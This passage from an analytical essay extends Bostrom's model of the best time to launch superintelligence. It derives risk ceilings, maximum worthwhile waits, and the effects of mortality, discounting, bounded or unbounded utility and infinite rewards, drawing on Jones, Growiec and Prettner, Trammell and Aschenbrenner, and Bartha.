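The faster progress reduces the risk, the lower the ceiling. If risk falls by 50 percent a year, the ceiling is 7 percent, because a short delay makes the launch much safer. If risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the ceiling is 85 percent. Waiting then achieves so little that people who expect an unlimited reward should accept any risk below that rather than wait a year. With no progress, the ceiling is 100 percent, as in a now-or-never choice.

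The ceilings for several speeds are below, along with the best waiting times for two levels of starting risk when the reward is unlimited. B is 5.5 percent throughout.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk ceiling | Best wait from 50% risk | Best wait from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | none | none |
| 5% | 52% | none | 8.5 years |
| 10% | 34% | 3.6 years | 8.0 years |
| 20% | 20% | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
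| 50% | 7% | 2.8 years | 3.4 years |
| 90% | 2% | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |

The best wait is longest when risk falls at an intermediate speed, a pattern Bostrom also finds in his tables. When progress is very slow, the risk is already below the ceiling, so waiting isn't worthwhile. When progress is very fast, the ceiling is low but the risk reaches it within a year or two. At intermediate speeds, the ceiling is low enough to justify waiting, and the risk takes longer to reach it. With a starting risk of 50 percent and a steady rate of progress, the best wait is at most 4.2 years, which occurs when risk falls by about 17 percent a year. With a starting risk of 80 percent, the maximum is 8.6 years, at about 6 percent a year.

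Some of the waits in Bostrom's tables are far longer than this. If life is twice as good after launch, and the risk starts at 80 percent and falls 0.1 percent a year, he reports a best wait of 122 years. If the risk doesn't fall at all, society should never launch. These results depend on the reward being limited. When life only becomes twice as good, the now-or-never cutoff is 72 percent, so launching at 80 percent risk is worse than never having the technology. People therefore lose nothing by postponing the launch, and they should wait however slowly the risk falls. A large enough reward raises the cutoff above 80 percent and removes this reason to wait. If the reward is unlimited, the recommendation changes from waiting 122 years to launching immediately, at the same 80 percent risk.

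Even with an unlimited reward, therefore, the best wait is a few years and the ceiling on acceptable risk stays fairly low when research is making real progress. If research is making no progress, an unlimited reward favors launching at risks that would be too high for a modest reward. The ceiling protects people only to the extent that waiting makes the launch safer, and it is hard to know how fast that happens.

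(Anyone checking these figures against Bostrom's should know about a misprint. In his table without discounting, the wait for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year appears as 14.3 years. A commenter who reprogrammed the model got 31.4, which is what the formula gives.)

### The longest wait that can beat launching now

The model also implies a limit on how long anyone should wait, regardless of how safety changes in the meantime. Bostrom doesn't state this limit, which is derived here, but Binder set a similar one for a society whose danger of extinction never falls below some level.

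Suppose the reward is unlimited. Launching today is worth C × (1 − p₀). A launch in year t is worth at most C × e^(−Bt), which is its value if researchers have removed every trace of danger by then. Waiting can beat launching now only if the second amount is larger, so

e^(−Bt) > 1 − p₀, which means t < −ln(1 − p₀)/B.

With a 50 percent risk today, the longest wait that can be worthwhile is 0.693/0.055, or 12.6 years. Even a guarantee of perfect safety in 13 years would not be worth waiting for, because by then death and discounting would have reduced the value of the reward by more than half. The limit is 11 months for a risk of 5 percent, 4.1 years for 20 percent and 29 years for 80 percent. A 50-year moratorium can be better than an immediate launch only if the risk today is above 94 percent.

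These limits are much longer than the best waits in the table above because they assume that waiting removes all the risk. But they hold for any pattern of progress, including decades of stagnation followed by a sudden breakthrough, and calculating them requires only today's risk and B.

When the reward is finite, the limit is looser, because the years of ordinary life before launch also count. A perfectly safe launch in year t is worth A(1 − e^(−Bt)) + C × e^(−Bt). In the example, this value stays above that of launching now for 13.7 years if life after launch is ten times as good, and for 21.5 years if it is twice as good. If life after launch is longer but no better, there is no limit, because launching now is worth 16.3 years and never launching is worth 18.2.

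All of this assumes a B of 5.5 percent. The limit is inversely proportional to B, so someone who put B at 0.55 percent could justify a wait ten times as long.

### Why impatience can point either way

Bostrom finds that greater impatience, expressed as a higher discount rate, can make the best launch date earlier or later. Discounting always leads to a later launch if success brings only a longer life, but to an earlier one if success also makes life sufficiently better.

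Discounting affects both factors in the launch threshold. It raises B, which makes delay worse and raises the ceiling. But it also shrinks the reward relative to ordinary life, because much of the reward lies in the distant future, while the years a failed launch would take away are near. That lowers the now-or-never cutoff. Whether discounting makes the launch earlier or later depends on which effect is larger.

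Bostrom doesn't say how much better life has to be for the direction to change, but we can work it out from his formula. (This derivation, too, is not in his paper.) Substituting the definitions of A, B and C into the threshold gives

p* = [m₀ + ρ − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + ρ)]/(m₀ + ρ + r).

Differentiating with respect to ρ gives a fraction with a positive denominator and the numerator

(1 − q₀/q₁) × r − (q₀/q₁) × (m₀ − m₁).

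The terms containing ρ cancel. A higher discount rate therefore raises the threshold, and brings the launch forward, whenever

q₁/q₀ > 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r.

In the example, (m₀ − m₁)/r is 0.0243/0.105, or 0.23. Impatience is therefore a reason to launch earlier if life after launch is more than 1.23 times as good as it is today, and a reason to wait if the improvement is smaller. This threshold does not depend on ρ, so it is the same for slightly impatient and very impatient people.

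The faster risk falls, the less life has to improve before discounting brings the launch forward. If risk falls by 1 percent a year, life has to become 3.4 times as good. If it falls by 50 percent a year, an improvement of 4 percent is enough. The tables in Bostrom's appendix fit this pattern. When life becomes twice as good, the improvement is enough if risk falls by 10 percent a year but not if it falls by 1 percent. At 10 percent, from a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait shortens from 7.7 to 6.7 to 5.7 years as the discount rate rises from 1.5 to 3 to 5 percent. At 1 percent, from a starting risk of 80 percent, the same increases lengthen it from 21.9 to 27.1 to 31.4 years.

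The condition also confirms that discounting always delays the launch when success brings only a longer life, because q₁/q₀ is then exactly 1 and the right-hand side is above 1 whenever the technology reduces mortality. When quality of life grows without limit, the condition holds at any speed of progress, so discounting can only raise the acceptable risk. People who care less about the future should then accept a greater chance of losing it, because they lose more by waiting for a safer launch.

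## Whose mortality and which discount rate set the ceiling?

With an unlimited reward, the highest risk worth accepting is B/(B + r), where r is the rate of safety progress and B is the rate at which delay reduces the reward. People who agree about r can still disagree widely about B. A terminally ill patient may lose the whole reward by dying before the launch, while humanity loses it only by going extinct first.

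In the table below, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and nobody has any pure time preference.

| Whose loss counts | Yearly rate of loss (B) | Risk ceiling | Best wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a 10% yearly death rate | 10% | 49% | 3 months |
| People now alive, at a constant death rate of 1/40 | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
| People now alive, at today's actual death rate | 0.75% | 7% | 19 years |
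| Humanity, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |

The last row is the case in Binder's model.

The two rows for people now alive differ because people do not die at a constant rate. The 62 million deaths a year that Bostrom counts are 0.75 percent of a population of roughly 8.3 billion, well below his 2.5 percent. Both figures are right, but at a constant 2.5 percent a year, 22 percent of people would die within ten years, while at today's rate only about 7 percent will, because most deaths come late in life.

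A choice about the next decade or two depends on deaths in those years, so the lower mortality rate fits it better. On a person-affecting view, the simple model therefore overstates the deaths from a short delay by a factor of about three. The rate will rise as the people now alive grow older, so the best wait is somewhat shorter than 19 years. The correction matters less to impatient people. With a time preference of 3 percent, it lowers the ceiling from 34 to 26 percent.

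### When births replace deaths

On the impersonal view, a death before launch does not reduce the number of people who will enjoy the reward, provided that someone else is born. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work out what this does to the discount rate. In their model, a share m of people die each year, births add a share b, and humanity goes extinct with probability M. Nobody is impatient for any other reason. When the rates are small, the yearly discount rate is approximately:

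- m + M for a selfish person, who doesn't care whether death comes alone or with everyone else's
- m + M − b for the head of a family line, or for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare over the long run
- M alone for either of them if births exactly balance deaths

They also consider a "selfish gene" perspective. A death removes a whole genome, but a birth passes on only about half of one, so births make up for only part of the loss. Many parents may feel something similar about their descendants. If a birth makes up for half a death, B is half the death rate plus the extinction risk. With a death rate of 2.5 percent and an extinction risk of 0.1 percent, that is 1.35 percent, and the ceiling is 11 percent. (Growiec and Prettner do not study launch dates. This calculation puts their discount rates into the ceiling formula.)

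When births outnumber deaths, B can fall to zero or below, and the formula then needs separate treatment.

The paradox in Growiec and Prettner's title is that people who come to believe in a higher extinction risk become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing extinction. They allow one exception, for measures that people expect to lower the extinction risk itself. Similarly, in the launch problem, raising the yearly extinction risk from 0.1 to 1 percent raises humanity's ceiling from 0.9 to 8.7 percent, so a more endangered society should take a bigger gamble. This holds only for dangers other than the launch. The danger of the launch itself counts toward the catastrophe probability p and is a reason to wait.

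### Ten million years or nine

Bostrom would accept 10 million years of delay to reduce existential risk by one percentage point, which assumes a very small B. Each year of delay wastes at most about a billionth of what the galaxies offer, so it takes 10 million years to waste 1 percent.

If that waste were the only loss, the ceiling would be about one in 100 million. Even then, the best wait would be far shorter than 10 million years. A risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year reaches one in 100 million in about 170 years, and further delay gains almost nothing. Ten million years is the longest delay worth accepting to cut the risk by one percentage point, and steady research would achieve that cut much sooner.

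The percentage point also has to be a net gain, after subtracting any risk of extinction during the delay. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year delay cancels a one-point gain. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes contribute very little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year for all of them combined. If these were the only dangers, the ceiling would be about one in 92,000, and the best wait starting from a 50 percent risk would be a century. The impersonal case for launching sooner depends on dangers that people create, such as war and engineered diseases.

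McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, makes this comparison with his own rough numbers. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. He concludes that delay reduces total risk as long as all other existential risks add up to less than about 1 percent a year. With his numbers, though, the break-even point should be about 2 percent. A catastrophe during the wait changes the outcome only if the launch would have succeeded, which is about half the time, so a 2 percent yearly risk lowers the chance of success by about one percentage point, as much as a year of research raises it.

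Bostrom's answer for the person-affecting view was less one-sided and depended on how long people might live. Future people drop out of the calculation because different policies lead to different people being born, so our choice makes hardly any particular future person better or worse off. If nobody alive in 2003 could live long enough to enjoy the resources of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He put that loss in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, which would make extinction a very important concern but not an overriding one. However, he thought the chance of living that long was at least 1 percent, and even that small chance could be worth an enormous amount.

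The 2026 paper therefore takes up a question the 2003 paper left open, and its recommended delays of a few years do not contradict the earlier claim about millions of years. Bostrom warned that his own impersonal analysis of launch dates "might never get done". When a commenter objected to the person-affecting stance, he replied that he would not argue that it was correct or that he endorsed it all things considered. He thought it might be one component of a more plausible view, or one caucus in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories share a decision.

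Suppose such a parliament gives half its weight to the chance that a person now alive reaches the world after launch, and half to the chance that humanity does. If the yearly losses are 2.5 percent and 0.1 percent respectively, and a 50 percent launch risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 16 years, when the risk is 9 percent. Under the person-affecting view alone, the best wait is 9 years, when the risk is 19 percent. The equal split is a choice, however, and if the parliament weighted people by their number instead, those now alive would have almost no influence, because future people could outnumber them so greatly.

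Another commenter on the forum version said that, by the same analysis, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tenuous chance of immortality. The model would not justify every such gamble, since a launch with almost no chance of success fails even the now-or-never test. But earlier generations died younger, so their ceilings would have been higher than today's, and the future people whose interests they would have ignored include everyone now alive.

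### Why patience can justify a 91 percent risk

Jones finds that how much risk someone who cares equally about all future generations would accept depends on whether the technology also lengthens life. In his now-or-never model, the basic discount rate is net of births. He lowers it from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, and adding a death rate of 1 percent gives a total of 0.55 percent. The cutoff for infinite consumption then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when risk aversion (γ) is 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent when it is 3. As the total discount rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff.

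Infinite consumption only brings people sooner to a maximum level of well-being that ordinary growth would approach anyway. To a patient society, getting there sooner is a small gain compared with the very long future it would lose in a catastrophe.

If success also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent at γ = 2, and from 26.9 to 91.0 percent at γ = 3. Halving the death rate lowers the total discount rate from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes the future effectively eleven times as long (2,000 years instead of 182). Society can therefore accept any risk up to about 91 percent (1 − 1/11), even without counting the value of the extra consumption.

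This looks inconsistent with the claim that individual deaths cancel out on the impersonal view, but the two results assume different things about births. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. He acknowledges the concern and points to his example of a doubled lifespan that is worth a 50 percent risk. In that example, the number of births is the same every year, so doubling the lifespan doubles the population only once. He concludes that the constant birth rate is not important to his point, though without it the acceptable risk falls from 91 percent to 50 percent.

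In both examples, longer lives add to the number of people alive. Suppose instead that the planet can support only so many people, and that births fall as deaths do. Total welfare is then the same whether ten people live for 100 years each or five live for 200, and the cutoff falls back towards zero. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare has no reason to risk extinction for longer lives unless those lives are also better or there are more people to live them.

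The option to wait also changes Jones's result. With his low discount rate, a year of delay reduces the reward by only 0.55 percent. If research cut the risk by a tenth each year, a society that would accept a 91 percent risk in a now-or-never choice should wait until the risk was below 5 percent.

### Should later good count for less?

Pure time preference has its largest effect on the impersonal view. A rate of 3 percent raises the ceiling from 19 to 34 percent for people now alive, given a death rate of 2.5 percent, and from 0.9 to 23 percent for humanity, given an extinction risk of 0.1 percent. Someone who takes the impersonal view but keeps a conventional discount rate will therefore accept a higher risk than someone who takes the person-affecting view without discounting.

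Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments that puts the average adult's rate at about 33 percent a year and finds that people are less patient about health than about money. According to the review, these estimates are very uncertain and depend heavily on context. Models of whole economies use rates of around 5 percent. People may be impatient partly because they know they could die, so neither figure measures pure time preference.

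If B is just the measured rate and the risk falls by a tenth a year, the ceiling is 76 percent at the experimental rate and 32 percent at the economy-wide rate. The 76 percent ceiling is hard to take seriously as a guide to policy, because at 33 percent a year, saving one life today would be worth as much as saving 17 lives in ten years.

Bostrom noted in 2003 that utilitarian philosophers commonly reject discounting for moral goods, but he doubted that they could hold this view without compromise if our actions might affect infinitely many people. In his 2026 paper, he doesn't argue that any of his three discount rates is right.

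Discounting is easier to defend on the person-affecting view, because a person who prefers a good year now to a good year later is trading off parts of their own life. On the impersonal view, the same 3 percent rate makes the welfare of someone born a century from now count about a twentieth as much as ours, and that person has not agreed to the trade.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date varies even among people now alive. Bostrom claims that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The old and sick are less likely to survive a delay. People with a poor quality of life have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

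The ceiling rises steeply with age because the death rate does. For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, whose death rate is about 0.07 percent a year, the ceiling is 0.7 percent. That is lower than humanity's ceiling in the table, so an entirely selfish 20-year-old should for now be as cautious as someone concerned only with the survival of the species. For a patient with a 10 percent yearly death rate, the ceiling is 49 percent.

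Poverty matters less as the reward grows. At a 3 percent discount rate, the launch threshold is about eight percentage points higher for someone whose life would become ten times as good than for someone whose life would become twice as good. This gap disappears if the reward is unlimited. Illness raises B itself, so its effect remains however large the reward becomes.

People may not want what these calculations recommend. Some will disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and an old person may prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild. Bostrom notes that young people also love their parents and grandparents, and expects these concerns for relatives to roughly cancel out.

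Many theories of social policy are prioritarian, meaning they give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this weighting makes the best launch date earlier, because the worse off gain most from an early launch. He adds that people in poor countries have less time to wait because their average remaining life expectancy is lower than in rich countries, though their younger populations narrow the gap.

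It is less clear whether the old or the young are worse off. The old are worse off if we count remaining years and the young if we count years already lived, though Bostrom thinks the second measure is wrong. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less so far. Bostrom thinks total lifespan is a better measure, and it treats the two alike. In rich countries it would also favour an earlier launch, because young people can expect decades of medical progress to give them longer total lifespans than most older people.

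### Is seventy years enough?

Bostrom's "full cup" view is the biggest threat to this argument. On this view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer adds little. The centuries of extra life after a launch would then be worth little, although a better quality of life would still count. The young would have the most to lose from a failed launch, because they have not yet had their seventy years, and the strongest claim to priority. Bostrom accepts that the best wait would become significantly longer.

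He replies that the full-cup view rests on confusing age with what now comes with it, such as illness, pain, loneliness and the loss of abilities. If a launch restored people's health and youth, and their friends and families could also expect to live on, he sees no reason why years after the seventieth should lose their value. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated the patients' reluctance to give up time, and patients who were still alive a year later were even less willing to do so.

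The study is good evidence that very old people value staying alive, but it fits less well with the claim that the sick should gamble for a better life. Someone who won't give up more than a twelfth of their remaining time for excellent health values that time much more than better health. For patients like these, the case for an early launch has to be that it could extend their lives.

### If medicine improves first

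A society that learned to slow ageing without the dangerous technology could justify waiting longer. Bostrom supposes that people become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then expose them to about as much risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. They could begin to delay as soon as they saw the improvement coming, before death rates had changed.

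He also calculates the effect in a model where safety research goes quickly at first and then slows. The system is ready to launch, but launching it immediately carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. The risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. Life after success is twice as good, and extra years have slightly diminishing value.

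| Death rate while waiting | Time preference | Best pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3% | 2.6 years |
| 1/40 | 3% | 6.3 years |
| 1/1,400 | 3% | 18.0 years |
| 1/1,400 | 1.5% | 33.8 years |

When the initial risk is 20 percent and people have a 3 percent time preference, the pause lasts 1.3 years with or without the same medical breakthrough. Research has already made its quick gains by then, and impatience makes further waiting unattractive even when hardly anyone is dying. The breakthrough's effect on the ceiling depends heavily on that impatience. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, lowering the death rate from 1/40 to 1/1,400 reduces the ceiling from 34 to 23 percent for people with a 3 percent time preference, and from 19 to 0.7 percent for people with none.

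Bostrom doubts that such a breakthrough will arrive just as superintelligence becomes possible, because new treatments need long trials and then years to reach most of the world. He thinks a sudden rise in mortality is more likely at that point than a sudden fall, through new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones or a major war.

### If danger changes as society grows

On the impersonal view, what matters most is how the background risk of extinction will change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat this risk as a function δ(A) of the level of technology, A. The total danger that a society passes through is its yearly risk at each level, multiplied by the time it spends there:

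total danger = ∫ δ(A) × (1/speed of progress at A) dA.

Faster progress through the same levels of technology means less time at each, which reduces the total risk. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. Stopping progress would not prevent it either. A world that kept returning to the technology of 1924 would have to survive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century repeatedly.

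They also give a reason to expect the risk to fall eventually. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and their lives are worth more, so they sacrifice more consumption for safety. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the yearly risk rises at first and then declines, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. It can occur at any discount rate, as long as governments choose policy well.

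Whether this is a reason to launch early depends on how long the dangerous period will last. Suppose the yearly extinction risk is 1 percent for the next 20 years and then disappears, while the launch risk is 8 percent today and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting for the danger to pass gives humanity about an 81 percent chance of a safe launch, compared with 92 percent for launching now. If the yearly extinction risk is only 0.2 percent, waiting gives a 95 percent chance.

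The general argument for speed doesn't apply to the launch itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the risks that come from developing a technology as a separate category, and find that acceleration has an ambiguous effect on them. If an experiment is equally dangerous whenever it takes place, doing it earlier doesn't change the long-run risk. In another of their examples, safety improves over time regardless of technology, and faster progress makes catastrophe certain when humanity could otherwise have survived. Launch risk resembles this example whenever safety research needs time that faster development would take away.

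## Does the ceiling hold if value levels off, or if the reward is truly infinite?

In October 2018 a post on Econlib described a coin flip in which heads brings healthy immortality and tails brings instant death. The expected value looks infinite, but the blogger suspected that almost nobody would accept and admitted to shuddering at the idea. One reader replied that he would flip the coin at 90, or perhaps 85. Another, aged 25, also preferred to wait.

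The coin never gets safer, so the basic timing model gives these readers no reason to wait. If someone has a 40 percent chance of dying before 85, waiting until then cuts their chance of immortality from 50 to 30 percent, but gives them roughly an ordinary life first. If immortality has a value of 1 and an ordinary life has a value of L, waiting is better when 0.3 + 0.7L > 0.5, or L > 0.29. L would be zero if value were proportional to years lived, because immortality is infinitely long. People who would wait must therefore value additional years less and less as a life gets longer.

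### When extra years count for less

Bostrom makes a similar observation about smaller prizes. Few people, he thinks, would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, even with $10,000 or an extra year of life added to the winning side. He represents this reluctance with a power utility function,

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where x is the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years from today and γ measures how quickly extra years lose value. (Jones's γ measures the same thing for consumption.) From research in health economics, Bostrom takes a main value of 0.26 for γ, with 0.15 and 0.35 as low and high alternatives. At 0.26, twice as much life is worth only 1.67 times as much, so a person would refuse the coin flip unless the winning side offered at least 2.55 times as much life.

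A failed launch in year t leaves people with the ordinary years they have already enjoyed, A(1 − e^(−Bt)). A successful one adds the reward, C × e^(−Bt). Bostrom applies the utility function to each total and weights the results by their probabilities. In the earlier example, a 50 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, B is 5.5 percent and success makes life twice as good. Applying the utility function there raises the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years and lowers the risk at launch from 25 to 21 percent. Bostrom's tables show changes of similar size.

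He does not work out what happens to the ceiling, but it follows from his formula. When C is very large, the ordinary years before launch hardly matter, and the expected utility of a launch in year t is proportional to

(1 − p) × (C × e^(−Bt))^(1−γ) = C^(1−γ) × (1 − p) × e^(−(1−γ)Bt).

This is the expression from the basic model with (1 − γ)B in place of B. The size of the reward still cancels out, and the risk ceiling becomes

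(1 − γ)B/[(1 − γ)B + r].

With γ at 0.26, the ceiling is 28 percent instead of 34, and Bostrom's alternative values of γ give 31 and 25 percent. The ceiling falls because losing 5.5 percent of an enormous reward now reduces its utility by only 4.1 percent, while a higher chance of success is worth as much as before.

Power utility has no maximum when γ is below 1. As a check, Bostrom tries an exponential function, u(x) = (1 − e^(−κx))/κ, which has a maximum. He sets κ at 0.004 so that the two functions imply the same aversion to risk at 65 discounted years, the size of the reward when life becomes twice as good. This caps exponential utility at 250. Bostrom reports that power functions usually fit people's choices better, and that the two give broadly similar launch dates in his scenarios, although the exponential can lead to much more caution when the reward is large.

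The difference becomes clear when rewards are far larger than those in his tables. The waits below come from his formula, with a starting risk of 50 percent. They include waits for logarithmic utility, the power function's limit as γ approaches 1.

| Quality of life after launch | Every year counts fully | Power (γ = 0.26) | Logarithmic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as good | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 13.0 years | 7.4 years |
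| 10 times as good | 4.1 years | 6.1 years | 13.4 years | 7.4 years |
| 1,000 times as good | 3.6 years | 5.6 years | 19.0 years | 52 years |
| Without limit | 3.6 years | 5.5 years | ever longer | ever longer |

In the last two columns, the launch threshold falls to zero as the reward grows, so a larger reward justifies a longer wait. With logarithmic utility, a successful launch is worth roughly ln C − Bt. A year's delay reduces this value by about B regardless of C, but each percentage point of safety adds ln C/100, which grows with C. The threshold is therefore close to B/(r × ln C) for very large C. It falls slowly, and even if life became a million times as good, the best wait would be about 25 years.

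Exponential utility leads to longer waits because a reward thousands of times larger than the scale on which utility levels off can shrink for decades with little loss of utility. During that time, research can remove nearly all the danger. Bostrom's remark that it hardly matters whether life becomes 1,000 or 10,000 times better holds for the first two columns of waits, but with exponential utility, going from 1,000 to 10,000 lengthens the best wait from 52 to 86 years.

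The logarithmic waits are long even for modest rewards because the function counts only future years. If a launch fails today, that total is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the function rules out launching today at any risk above zero. Counting the years people have already lived would remove this oddity.

### An early death is also a gamble

These results depend on how the formula treats people who die before the launch. Bostrom's x is an average over everyone now alive. If 22 percent of people die during a ten-year wait, the average reward shrinks by 22 percent, and a utility function that levels off makes that loss look small. But his coin flip concerns one person's life, and for that person, dying of cancer a year before the launch is about as bad as being killed by it.

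One can treat both deaths as risks by keeping the chance of survival outside the utility function. A person now alive reaches a successful launch in year t with probability e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p). Only the effect of impatience on the reward then goes inside the function. With logarithmic utility, success is worth about ln C − ρt, and as C grows the second term stops mattering. The best date is the one that maximises the chance of getting there, and the ceiling is

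m₀/(m₀ + r) = 0.025/0.130, or about 19 percent.

The same change raises the ceiling for power utility to 31 percent, because 1 − γ multiplies only the impatience part of B. Even the exponential function now has a ceiling of about 19 percent. Someone who dies just before the launch loses nearly all the difference in value between an ordinary lifespan and the best possible one, and that loss doesn't shrink as the reward grows.

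This version fits Bostrom's motivation better, because the evidence for γ comes from how individuals value length of life. A planner who cares about average lifespan and is cautious about that average could still defend the first version. But an unlimited reward supports unlimited patience only if the planner has that outlook, since diminishing value alone is not enough.

### A limit on what a year can be worth

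Jones limits how much a single year of life can be worth. With his γ set to 2, a year is worth 6 today and can be worth at most 7. If the choice is to launch now or never, and consumption would not otherwise grow, the highest risk of catastrophe worth accepting for infinite consumption in his model is one in seven.

Jones does not model waiting, but his figures fit the launch threshold directly. His total discount rate of 2 percent serves as B. Ordinary life is worth A = 6/0.02 = 300, and the reward is C = 7/0.02 = 350. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, then

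p* = [0.02/(0.02 + 0.105)] × (1 − 300/350) = 0.160 × 0.143 = 2.3 percent.

A society that starts at 50 percent should wait 29 years. Greater wealth after launch can't raise the threshold any further, because consumption is already infinite. It also doesn't push the threshold towards zero, as exponential utility does for average lifespans. Every year of delay replaces a year worth 7 with a year worth 6.

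Ordinary growth lowers the threshold further. If consumption c grows by 2 percent a year, another year of waiting brings utility of 7 − 1/c. Waiting and launching are equally good when

7 − 1/c + r × p × 350 = 7 × (1 − p), which gives p* = (1/c)/(7 + 350r).

At today's consumption (c = 1), the threshold is again 2.3 percent, but it falls by 2 percent a year as people get richer and have less to gain. A risk that starts at 50 percent reaches the threshold after 36 years, when both are 1.1 percent. If research reduced the risk by less than about 2 percent a year, it would never reach the threshold, and society should rely on ordinary growth permanently.

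A pause also changes the answer when society can choose how much to use the technology. In Jones's simpler model, where all the growth and danger from running the AI arrive at once, it was best to run the AI for four and a half years at γ = 2 and a 1 percent yearly risk, with a total risk of 4 percent.

Suppose instead that society can pause first, and each year of pause cuts the yearly risk by a fraction r, here a tenth. Let V be the value of the best run available after the pause, on the scale where life today is worth 6, and let H be that run's total hazard, the yearly risk multiplied by the years of use. Another year of pause raises the chance of surviving the run by a proportion r × H, which adds r × H × V in value. At a 2 percent discount rate, the delay also reduces value by 0.02 × (V − 6).

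The two are equal after about 25 years, when the yearly risk has fallen below 0.08 percent. The best run then lasts nearly 30 years and multiplies consumption by 19, at a total risk of 2.2 percent. Pausing therefore leads to much more use of the technology at about half the danger. The length of the pause depends heavily on the assumption that research can keep up its pace for 25 years.

### Does value have a maximum?

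The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that value must level off. Lehmann summarises his argument in *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*. If utility is unbounded, then for any chance of success, however small, some prize would be good enough to make a gamble between that prize and death better than a long and happy life. Aumann found this very unreasonable.

Diminishing value is not enough to avoid the problem. The forum essay *St. Petersburg Demon* imagines a demon who keeps offering to double the good in the world at some risk of losing everything. A person with logarithmic utility might decline to double the years of life, but the demon can offer to double their utility instead. The essay concludes that a person can consistently stop accepting only if they believe that no possible universe is twice as good as the one already on offer.

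The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice also provide a formal argument for a maximum, because they imply that utility is bounded. *Utility need not be bounded* replies that this argument is circular if someone chooses the axioms because they imply bounded utility and has no independent reason to believe that utility is bounded.

Both sides, like Beckstead and Thomas in their objection to recklessness, consider gambles that a person must accept or refuse as they stand. Choosing a launch date is less extreme because the person can also wait. In the standard example, someone with unbounded utility and a steadily improving technology still won't launch at a risk above 34 percent, so a person can reject reckless launches without accepting that utility has a maximum. If waiting no longer reduces the risk, however, how large a gamble is acceptable depends on whether utility has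 a maximum.

### When the reward is literally infinite

Expected value can't rank launch dates if the reward is infinite rather than just very large. The same problem arises in Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs everything a person could gain on earth by not believing in God. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, explains that the usual justification for maximising expected utility rests on axioms that an infinite reward violates, including the axiom that a higher chance of the better prize is preferable.

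Bartha also describes an objection from the philosopher Alan Hájek. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to seek God has the same infinite expectation as someone who seeks God directly. So does someone who tries hard not to believe, provided there is some chance of failing. By the same reasoning, a permanent ban on launching has infinite expected value if there is any chance somebody breaks the ban and succeeds. An infinite reward therefore gives no reason to prefer launching to a ban, let alone one launch date to another.

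Bartha discusses a simple remedy from the philosopher George Schlesinger: if two acts offer the same prize, the better act is the one more likely to win it. A 99.9999 percent chance of paradise is clearly better than a 0.0001 percent chance. By this rule, a person now alive should choose the launch date that maximises their chance of living to see a successful launch. That gives a ceiling of m₀/(m₀ + r), or 19 percent, the same as logarithmic utility with survival kept outside.

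Critics called Schlesinger's rule ad hoc, and Bartha sets out to give it a foundation. He replaces the utility of an outcome with its utility relative to another outcome, measured from a base point that is no better than either. For example, if the base point is death today and the standard is paradise today, an outcome has a relative utility of 0.6 when a person is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of paradise and a 40 percent chance of death. Its relative utility is zero if the person would give it up for any chance of paradise, however small. The rule is then to maximise expected utility relative to the best outcome. It needs only ordinary numbers between 0 and 1, and it ranks an 80 percent chance of paradise above a 50 percent chance.

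To use this for launch dates, one has to ask how paradise in a year compares with paradise today. Suppose that a person would accept a 3 percent risk of death to avoid the delay, and would do the same for each further year. Paradise in year t then has a relative utility of e^(−ρt), with ρ at about 3 percent. The expected relative utility of a launch in year t is

e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p) × e^(−ρt) = e^(−Bt) × (1 − p).

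This is the quantity that the basic model maximises for an unlimited reward, and its ceiling is again 34 percent.

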